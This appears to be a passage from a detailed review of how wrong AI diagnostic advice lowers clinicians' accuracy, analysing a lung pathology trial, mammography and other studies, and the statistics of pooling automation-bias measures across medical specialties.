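The trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* used natural errors and complete microscope slides. Eight pathologists read 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart, and the researchers randomised which came first. For each case, the pathologists had one of four tasks:

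- deciding whether a biopsy showed a tumour that had started in the lung or spread there
- deciding whether tissue frozen during surgery was benign or malignant
- telling adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, two common types of lung cancer
- identifying the organ where a tumour had started.

The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings made with its help, and pathologists were right in 26 of those (21.7%). Of the 93 answers that matched the wrong output, 81 had already been wrong without the AI, and 12 were harmful switches, where the pathologist had been right without it. The unaided figures below add the right answers that pathologists kept to those they abandoned after seeing the AI's output.

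| Task | Readings with a wrong AI output | Right without AI | Right with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started in the lung or spread there | 24 | 16 (67%) | 13 (54%) | −12.5 points |
| Benign or malignant | 16 | 3 (19%) | 4 (25%) | +6.3 points |
| Type of lung cancer | 24 | 6 (25%) | 2 (8%) | −16.7 points |
| Organ of origin | 56 | 9 (16%) | 7 (13%) | −3.6 points |
| All tasks | 120 | 34 (28%) | 26 (22%) | −6.7 points |

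Pathologists also corrected four wrong answers, so the net loss was eight right answers, or 6.7 points. All eight pathologists read every case, so the 120 readings come from 15 cases. The differences between tasks are therefore very uncertain. The benign-or-malignant row, for example, depends on two cases.

When the AI was wrong, pathologists gave up 12 of their 34 initially right answers (35%), so the small loss in accuracy doesn't mean they were good at resisting wrong advice. When the AI was right, they gave up only 20 of 4,347 right answers (0.5%), so ordinary inconsistency between readings probably explains few of the 12 switches. It could explain some, because people change their minds more readily on hard cases.

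These 15 cases were exceptionally hard. In two of the tasks with only two possible answers, unaided accuracy was 19% and 25%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the slides evidently misled most pathologists. The frozen slides might have misled any pathologist, because the reference standard came from tissue that the laboratory processed more thoroughly after surgery.

The researchers also divided all 658 cases into thirds by the pathologists' unaided accuracy. Judging by the AI's reported accuracy in each third, 13 of its 15 errors were among the hardest cases, two in the middle third and none among the easiest. All 15 were also in the third of cases where the AI was least confident. Pathologists didn't see its confidence, but seeing it could have warned them. They wouldn't get that warning if researchers planted an error with a high confidence score.

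Comparing pathologists' accuracy with correct and wrong advice would mostly have measured case difficulty. With the AI, they were right in 93.3% of readings when its output was correct and 21.7% when it was wrong, a gap of 72 points. Without it, they had scored 84.5% and 28.3% on the same two sets of cases. About 56 of the 72 points therefore come from the greater difficulty of the 15 cases where the AI was wrong, 9 from the benefit of correct advice and 7 from the loss caused by wrong advice.

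With wrong advice, the inexperienced mammography readers were 19.8% accurate, almost the same as the pathologists, who had started much lower. The readers' unaided accuracy was about 49% according to the deference model, which implies a loss of about 30 points, more than four times the loss in the lung trial.

The mammography estimate is too high if the mammograms with planted errors were harder than the rest. If unaided readers would have been right on only 28% of them, as on the lung slides, the loss would be about 9 points. The mammograms are unlikely to have been that hard, because planted errors aren't concentrated in hard cases as an AI's own errors are.

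Planted errors might have caused a larger loss in the lung trial. Pathologists' unaided accuracy across all cases was 83.2%. If the researchers had planted errors on randomly chosen cases and pathologists had again given up 35% of their right answers, accuracy on those cases would have fallen by about 29 points instead of 7. The true loss would probably have been smaller than 29 points, because pathologists might keep more of their right answers on easier cases. Even so, the choice of cases could explain most of the difference between the lung and mammography losses.

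Which group looks easier to mislead can also depend on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of unaided accuracy. The clinicians in the 2023 JAMA experiment lost 11.3 points and the pathologists lost 6.7, but the clinicians lost only 15% of their unaided accuracy, while the pathologists lost 24%. Neither ranking is reliable, because the JAMA baseline has weaknesses and there were few lung cases, but the reversal shows how strongly a percentage-point loss depends on the starting accuracy.

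### How often the AI is wrong

The share of wrong AI outputs can affect the accuracy loss indirectly, because clinicians who keep noticing errors may trust the AI less and defer to it less often. This share varies greatly between studies.

| Study | Material | Origin of the errors | Share of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Mammograms | Planted | 12 of 50 mammograms (24%) |
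| Gaube and colleagues | Case description and chest X-ray | Planted at random | 2 of 8 X-rays (25%) |
| Leroy and colleagues | Patient records | Natural, selected by the researchers | 10 of 42 decisions (24%) |
| *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* | Written vignettes | Natural | 8 of 16 vignettes (50%) |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | Microscope slides | Natural | 15 of 658 cases (2%) |

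Even when a study uses errors the AI actually made, the share of wrong advice in the study may not match the AI's usual error rate. Leroy and colleagues deliberately chose two children about whom their tool was wrong, although the tool had previously performed about as well as human experts. In the vignette study with a 50% share, the researchers counted the AI as wrong only if its list of ten diagnoses omitted the correct one. Scoring only its first suggestion would have produced an error rate at least as high.

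Research on automation gives some reason to expect that people defer less to a system that makes more errors. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* summarises findings that trust falls quickly after an error and is hard to restore fully, even when the system then performs steadily. Jackson and colleagues also describe a study in which wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI.

Case difficulty also matters. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a system less accurate when it failed on easy tasks than when it failed on hard ones. Planting errors on easy cases could put more right answers at risk, but it could also make the errors easier to notice, and a clinician who notices one may be more careful with the next. An AI can be wrong on hard cases without losing much trust, particularly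 if clinicians never learn the right answers. This evidence does not come specifically from clinicians, so the strength of the effect in a reading room is uncertain.

Researchers can also influence trust through the order of the cases and what they say about the AI. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions. Gaube and colleagues told participants that the supposed AI performed on par with experts, even though a quarter of its advice was wrong. Both choices probably made participants defer to the AI more than its record in the experiment justified.

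In the lung trial, pathologists' final answers matched the AI's output in 93% of readings. Following an AI that is right 97.7% of the time is usually sensible, and overall accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%. Overall accuracy would have fallen by about one point if the researchers had planted errors on a random quarter of the cases, assuming that pathologists still gave up 35% of their right answers there and that the AI helped as much as before on the rest. The loss of about 29 points on that quarter would have outweighed the gains elsewhere.

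## Attempts to pool losses across specialties

Researchers can combine published studies of the harm from wrong AI advice in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and gives more weight to the more precise studies. A *random-effects* meta-analysis assumes that the true effect varies between studies and estimates its average and spread. I² is the share of the variation between study results that sampling error does not explain. A *prediction interval* is the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall, and it can be much wider than the confidence interval around the average.

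To calculate I², reviewers first compute Q, a weighted sum of the squared distances between each study's result and the average. If *k* studies differed only by chance, Q would be about k − 1, so

I² = (Q − (k − 1))/Q

and reviewers set negative values to zero. I² doesn't measure how far apart the results are. Large studies have little sampling error, so even modest differences between them produce a high I².

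### What each effect size assumes

Pooling works best with a measure that would be the same in every study if clinicians responded to wrong advice in the same way. The usual measures make different assumptions about what stays the same:

- The *risk difference* is the loss in percentage points. Pooling it assumes that wrong advice costs the same number of points whatever the unaided accuracy.
- The *risk ratio* divides one proportion by another. A ratio of right answers assumes that readers lose the same share of their right answers, while a ratio of errors assumes that their errors grow by the same factor. If unaided accuracy differs between studies and the advice does any harm, both assumptions can't be true.
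- The *odds ratio* assumes that the odds of a right answer fall by the same factor. It leads to the same conclusion whether researchers count right answers or errors.
- The *standardised mean difference* divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation of the scores. Pooling it assumes that a standard deviation means the same thing in every study.

The last assumption is easy to violate. Suppose equally skilled readers are right about 70% of the time and wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 10 percentage points. If each reads 10 cases, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 14 points, so the standardised difference is 0.7. If each reads 100 cases, the standard deviation is below 5 points and the standardised difference is 2.2.

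The other measures can give results that conflict just as badly. In the invented example below, two studies each collect 400 before-and-after decisions on wrong-AI cases. In both, readers know 40% of the answers and abandon 30% of their correct answers after seeing the advice. Unaided accuracy is 70% in the study with yes-or-no questions, because of lucky guesses, and 40% in the study with free-text answers.

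| Invented data | Yes or no | Free text | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right first answers | 280 | 160 | |
| Harmful switches | 84 | 48 | |
| Loss in percentage points | 21.0 | 12.0 | 92% |
| Risk ratio for errors | 1.70 | 1.20 | 97% |
| Odds ratio, unaided against wrong advice | 2.43 | 1.71 | 89% |
| Share of right first answers given up | 30% | 30% | 0% |

Readers in both studies respond to wrong advice identically but appear to differ greatly on three of the four measures. A random-effects analysis in percentage points would give an average loss of 16.4 points (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 25.2), which is wrong for both tasks. If each study had only 40 decisions and the same percentages, I² for the loss in points would fall from 92% to 16%. A low I² from small studies is therefore weak evidence that the studies agree.

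Like relative loss, the share given up is the same in both formats only if readers defer to wrong advice as often when they know the answer as when they are guessing.

The choice of scale changes how two losses compare. In the breast-imaging experiment with 20 residents, Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found that misleading estimates lowered accuracy by 10.7 points for the BI-RADS group (72.7% to 62.0%) and 16.7 points for the recommended next step (84.0% to 67.3%). The second loss is 1.6 times the first in points, 1.9 times on the logarithmic scale that meta-analyses use for odds ratios (1.63 and 2.56), and about 1.4 times as a share of right answers (15% and 20%).

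### Six medical settings and one measure of automation bias

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, made the most direct attempt to pool responses to wrong advice across specialties. They combined data from six of their own experiments, which involved more than 300 medical professionals. Participants recorded a diagnosis, saw the advice of a simulated AI and then gave a final answer. Two of the experiments, described earlier by Cabitza (2023), used different answer formats. Radiologists decided whether a knee scan was abnormal, while heart specialists and trainees wrote their ECG diagnoses in free text.

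| Setting | Readers and cases | Task | Automation bias (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 readers, 120 scans | Abnormal or not | −2.10 (−3.10 to −1.10) |
| Spinal X-ray | 7 readers, 12 images | Detecting fractures | −2.00 (−3.00 to −1.00) |
| ECG | 21 readers, 20 tracings | Free-text diagnosis | −1.50 (−2.60 to −0.40) |
| Colonoscopy | 30 videos | Assessing possible bleeding | −1.60 (−2.10 to −1.10) |
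| Capsule endoscopy | 30 cases | Assessing possible inflammation | −1.70 (−2.20 to −1.20) |
| Lower-bowel endoscopy | 30 cases | Grading ulcerative colitis | −1.20 (−1.70 to −0.70) |

The amount of evidence varies greatly between settings. The three endoscopy experiments had 274 participants in total. The spinal X-ray experiment produced 84 decisions, and its AI was right 78% of the time, so only about 18 of those decisions involved wrong advice.

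Cabitza and colleagues use the same eight patterns of right and wrong as Campagner and colleagues, and write each as three digits for the first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Pattern 100 means that the reader was right, the AI was wrong and the reader ended up wrong. Pattern 101 means that the reader kept the right answer despite wrong advice. The measure of automation bias compares the odds of the two patterns:

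AB = log [ N₁₀₀/(N − N₁₀₀) ] − log [ N₁₀₁/(N − N₁₀₁) ]

N₁₀₀ and N₁₀₁ are the numbers of decisions with each pattern, and N is the total number of decisions, including those with correct advice. A value of zero means readers gave up right answers as often as they kept them. The values are negative in all six settings, so readers kept right answers more often than they gave them up.

### Two pooled values for the same measure

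In the text of their paper, Cabitza and colleagues report a pooled automation bias of −1.83 (95% confidence interval −2.15 to −1.51), with an I² of 79.3%. Their table gives −1.50 (−1.70 to −1.30), and they do not explain the difference.

The published values for the six settings don't reproduce either result. Pooling them gives −1.57 (−1.83 to −1.31), and I² is zero because the intervals are wide and overlap heavily. The text and table may come from different versions of the analysis. The published values provide no good evidence that automation bias differed between the six settings, but they are too imprecise to show that it was the same.

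The text reports high heterogeneity for all the pooled measures.

| Measure | Pooled value in the text | I² |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy with AI | 3.5 points | 90.1% |
| Automation bias | −1.83 | 79.3% |
| Self-anchoring bias (keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice) | 0.56 | 94.0% |
| Deference | 28% of disagreements | 93.7% |
| Appropriate reliance | 28% of decisions | 90.0% |

The abstract gives the gain in accuracy as 2 points. I² for the gain in readers' confidence was even higher, at 97.6%.

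Some of these I² values may be too high because the analysis seems to understate sampling error. The paper's table lists deference for the knee scans as 13%, with a confidence interval of 12% to 15%. According to the paper, the variance formula uses the number of subjects and allows for similarity between one reader's answers. With 12 radiologists, it would give a margin of about 38 points either way. If the published intervals are much too narrow, chance explains more of the differences between settings.

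Cabitza and colleagues argue that the heterogeneity reflects the variety of tasks, participants and AI set-ups, and that this variety makes the findings more realistic. All six automation bias values are negative, so the variety supports a conclusion about the direction of the effect. But it doesn't make an average more useful for estimating the size of the loss in any one setting.

A negative value on this scale can still mean substantial harm, because zero corresponds to giving up half of all right answers when the advice is wrong. The negative values therefore don't support their conclusion that automation bias was "negligible". If the AI is wrong on 20% of cases and readers are right on 70% of those without help, −1.83 corresponds to a deference rate of about 15%, and −1.50 to about 20%. Accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong would fall by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points.

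The paper's other main conclusion is that readers' failure to adopt correct advice was the bigger problem. Its pooled value for self-anchoring bias is 0.56 in the text and 0.70 in the table, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. But a random-effects analysis of the six published values gives 0.49, with an interval that includes zero (−0.18 to 1.17).

### What the denominators do

Cabitza's 2023 study included a measure equivalent to relative self-reliance (RSR), which covers only cases where the reader's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong. The 2026 measure is the logarithm of the odds ratio that Campagner and colleagues prefer to RSR, so it also depends on how often the AI was wrong and on readers' unaided accuracy. The values below are for readers who always abandon 20% of their right first answers when the AI's advice is wrong.

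| Value of AB at a 20% deference rate | Unaided accuracy 50% | Unaided accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong on 20% of cases | −1.45 | −1.49 |
| AI wrong on all cases | −1.79 | −2.23 |

Dividing only by the right answers at risk would give −1.39 in all four cells. With the 2026 measure, readers with higher unaided accuracy look more resistant to wrong advice even though they defer equally often. The difference is tiny when the AI is wrong on 20% of cases, as it was in most of these experiments. It would matter a great deal in a pooled analysis that also included studies in which the AI was wrong on most cases.

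The larger problem for estimating accuracy loss is that the automation bias measure leaves out most of the effect of unaided accuracy. Cabitza's 2023 study reports unaided accuracies of 77% for less experienced and 81% for more experienced knee MRI readers, and 45% for novice and 66% for expert ECG readers. At the midpoints, and assuming unaided accuracy is the same on cases where the AI is wrong, the automation bias values imply deference rates of about 12% for knee MRI and 20% for ECGs, and accuracy losses of about 10 and 11 percentage points. The losses are similar because ECG readers would give up a much larger share of their right answers but had fewer to begin with. The intervals for the two settings overlap so much that even the difference in deference could be due to chance.

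Pooling this measure could therefore show how readily clinicians give up right answers. Converting the result into a loss in percentage points would also require unaided accuracy in each setting on the cases where the AI was wrong, which the 2026 paper doesn't report.

### The 26% figure from 2012

An older estimate, from before modern diagnostic AI, comes from a 2012 systematic review of automation bias by Goddard and two co-authors. Goddard's doctoral thesis reports the review's small meta-analysis in full. Three of the four studies in the meta-analysis were about computer interpretations of ECGs, and the fourth was about medication orders. The last column below is calculated from the published counts.

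| Study | Errors with wrong output | Errors in the control group | Risk ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGs with case descriptions, 1995 | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 | 17.1 points |
| ECGs, 2003 | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 | 8.3 points |
| Medication orders, 2006 | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 | 12.5 points |
| ECGs, 2009 | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 | 14.7 points |

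The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so wrong output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms. Across all four studies, the error rate was 54% with wrong output and 42% in the control groups, so accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower with wrong output. Pooling the decisions that avoided an error, instead of the errors, gives a 19% relative decrease in the chance of avoiding an error from the same counts.

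The comparison with a control group is a strength because it accounts for the errors clinicians would have made anyway. But the medication study doesn't quite fit, because its nurses looked for administration errors using either computer-generated or handwritten orders, which is different from receiving wrong advice or none. Leaving this study out hardly changes the pooled ratio.

The I² of 0% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because there were only four studies and their risk ratios ranged from 1.19 to 1.57. The analysis also treated decisions by the same person as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than the confidence interval suggests. In the 2003 study, 30 physicians made all 360 decisions. For the 2009 study, the totals of 112 and 98 are twice the 56 and 49 residents that the thesis describes, so the analysis probably counted two decisions from each resident.

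Goddard considered harmful switches the clearest measure of automation bias but did not pool them, because the studies that reported them had no control for the effect of the system. In four of these studies, harmful switches occurred in 6% to 11% of all cases. These percentages have the same denominator problem as the 2026 measure. In one study, clinicians were right in 29% of cases before using the system and switched from right to wrong in 7%, so they switched away from about a quarter of their right answers.

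### Reviews of the overall effect

Most other reviews compare clinicians' accuracy with and without AI on all cases. Hospitals can use this comparison to judge whether assistance helps on average, but it combines gains from correct advice with losses from wrong advice.

Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems*, did not pool their 37 studies because the diseases, outcomes and metrics differed too much. Sensitivity was reported in 81% of the studies, specificity in 70% and accuracy in 38%. They instead counted statistically significant changes. Of 107 results, 54 showed an increase with AI, four showed a decrease, and the rest showed no change or an unclear one. This count avoids a misleading average, but it does not measure the size of the effect. It can also miss a real loss when a study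 is small, and the median number of clinicians per study was four.

A 2024 meta-analysis of skin cancer diagnosis pooled ten studies. Sensitivity rose from 74.8% without AI to 81.1% with it, and specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%. Pooling sensitivity and specificity separately is better than pooling a single accuracy figure. But the studies used different answer formats, and the analysis required results expressed as cancer or no cancer. When the reviewers separated the formats, AI significantly improved specificity in studies where clinicians chose the most likely diagnosis, but not in those where they judged lesions benign or malignant. The review mentions two studies in which wrong recommendations made clinicians less accurate, but its pooled results don't separate those cases.

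*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025) pooled 23 studies in the same way. Sensitivity was 0.66 without AI and 0.79 with it, and specificity was 0.82 without AI and 0.87 with it. These figures also describe the overall effect of AI assistance.

*Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) pooled standardised mean differences from five randomised trials and found an average of 0.18 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.362; I² = 68.6%). The prediction interval ran from −0.24 to 0.60, so the effect in a new setting could be a loss or a much larger gain. The average was no longer statistically significant when the trial with the largest effect was removed. The review acknowledges that it can't address automation bias directly.

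Several details make this modest result hard to trust. The total of 12,657 "participants" adds patients in some trials to physicians in another. The review describes its largest trial as a study of chest X-rays but cites a trial on detecting bleeding in the brain. The four deep-learning trials average 0.38, and the remaining trial, with 58 physicians, has a value of 0.02. For the overall average to be 0.18, that small trial would need more than half of the total weight.

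Only two of the six analyses isolate the effect of wrong output.

| Review | Pooled measure | Only wrong-AI cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Goddard | Risk ratio for errors | Yes |
| Vasey and colleagues | None | No |
| Skin cancer meta-analysis, 2024 | Sensitivity and specificity | No |
| *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* | Sensitivity and specificity | No |
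| *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* | Standardised mean difference | No |
| Cabitza and colleagues | Log odds ratio for automation bias | Yes, although the denominators include all cases |

Overall gains can vary even if clinicians handle advice equally well. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, give a formula for final accuracy when the human answers first:

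final accuracy = H × A + [H × (1 − A) + (1 − H) × A] × R

H is the reader's unaided accuracy, A is the AI's accuracy, and R is the share of disagreements with the AI that the reader settles correctly. Assuming human and AI errors are independent, AI support raises accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when R is 60% and both H and A are 80%. With the same R, the gain is 12.3 points when H is 55% and A is 70%. A meta-analysis of overall gains would find heterogeneity between two such studies even though their readers were equally good at settling disagreements.

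The pooled "appropriate reliance" of 28% from the 2026 paper can't be used as R, because it is a share of all decisions, not of disagreements. With H and A both at 80%, using it would predict a fall in accuracy to 73%, but accuracy rose in all six experiments.

### Pooling within one format

The safest pooled estimate would combine studies that use the same answer format and comparison. For yes-or-no tasks, for example, reviewers could pool the difference in accuracy between wrong advice and no advice on the same cases, with separate estimates for missed findings and false alarms. They would have to exclude experiments that only compare wrong advice with correct advice.

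Studies that use the same task format can still differ in unaided accuracy, because some use much harder cases. Reviewers should therefore pool the share of right answers that participants gave up after wrong advice, as well as the loss in percentage points. Each study would need to report four counts for the cases where the AI was wrong: answers that stayed right, changed from right to wrong, changed from wrong to right, and stayed wrong.

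The counts also matter for I². Suppose the two studies in the invented example had published only their accuracy before and after the advice (70% and 49% for the yes-or-no study, 40% and 28% for the free-text study). A reviewer who treated the before and after answers as coming from different people would overestimate the sampling error, and I² for the loss in points would fall from 92% to 72%. Studies also need to report how many readers and cases produced the decisions. If each study had 20 readers who made 20 decisions each, and a reader's decisions had a correlation of 0.1, an analysis that accounted for the correlation would give an I² of 76% instead of 92%.

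In that example, I² is 0% on one scale and 97% on another, so reviewers should choose the scale before they see the results. In an editorial on meta-analyses of digital health research, Brini and Leung (2026) advise registering the research question and methods in advance.

Few studies are available for such an analysis. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, of which 13 reported results separately for correct and incorrect advice. Dividing these 13 by task format and comparison would leave some groups with one study or none.

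### Meta-regression across formats

Pooling studies within each task format can't show how much the format itself affects accuracy losses. *Meta-regression* is a way to estimate this by relating each study's result to its characteristics, such as the number of possible answers, unaided accuracy, the share of AI outputs that were wrong, the comparison used and whether the researchers planted the errors. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten studies per characteristic, so these five would require about 50 suitable studies, nearly four times the 13 in the review.

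If radiology studies mostly use yes-or-no questions and primary care studies mostly use free-text questions, a regression can't show whether a difference in accuracy loss comes from the doctors or from the task. More studies would resolve this only if they covered several formats within each specialty.

Unaided accuracy also causes a statistical problem because the loss is calculated from it. Lucky guesses in the unaided session raise both a study's starting accuracy and its measured loss. Across many small studies, this alone can make high starting accuracy seem to cause large losses.

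Data on individual decisions would solve much of the pooling problem. Each row would identify the reader and the case, and give the correct answer, the AI's output, and the reader's answers before and after the advice. Analysts could then allow for differences between readers and between cases, calculate every effect size from the same data, and distinguish switches to the AI's wrong answer from switches to a different wrong answer. They would also need to know the answer options, the order of the sessions and the source of the AI's errors.

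To test the effect of format more directly, researchers could give clinicians from one specialty the same cases and wrong advice, and randomly assign them to answer yes or no, choose from a list, or write a diagnosis. The correct answer and the AI's wrong answer would have to make sense in all three formats. For example, if the AI mistakes a melanoma for a mole, the yes-or-no version might ask whether the lesion is a melanoma.
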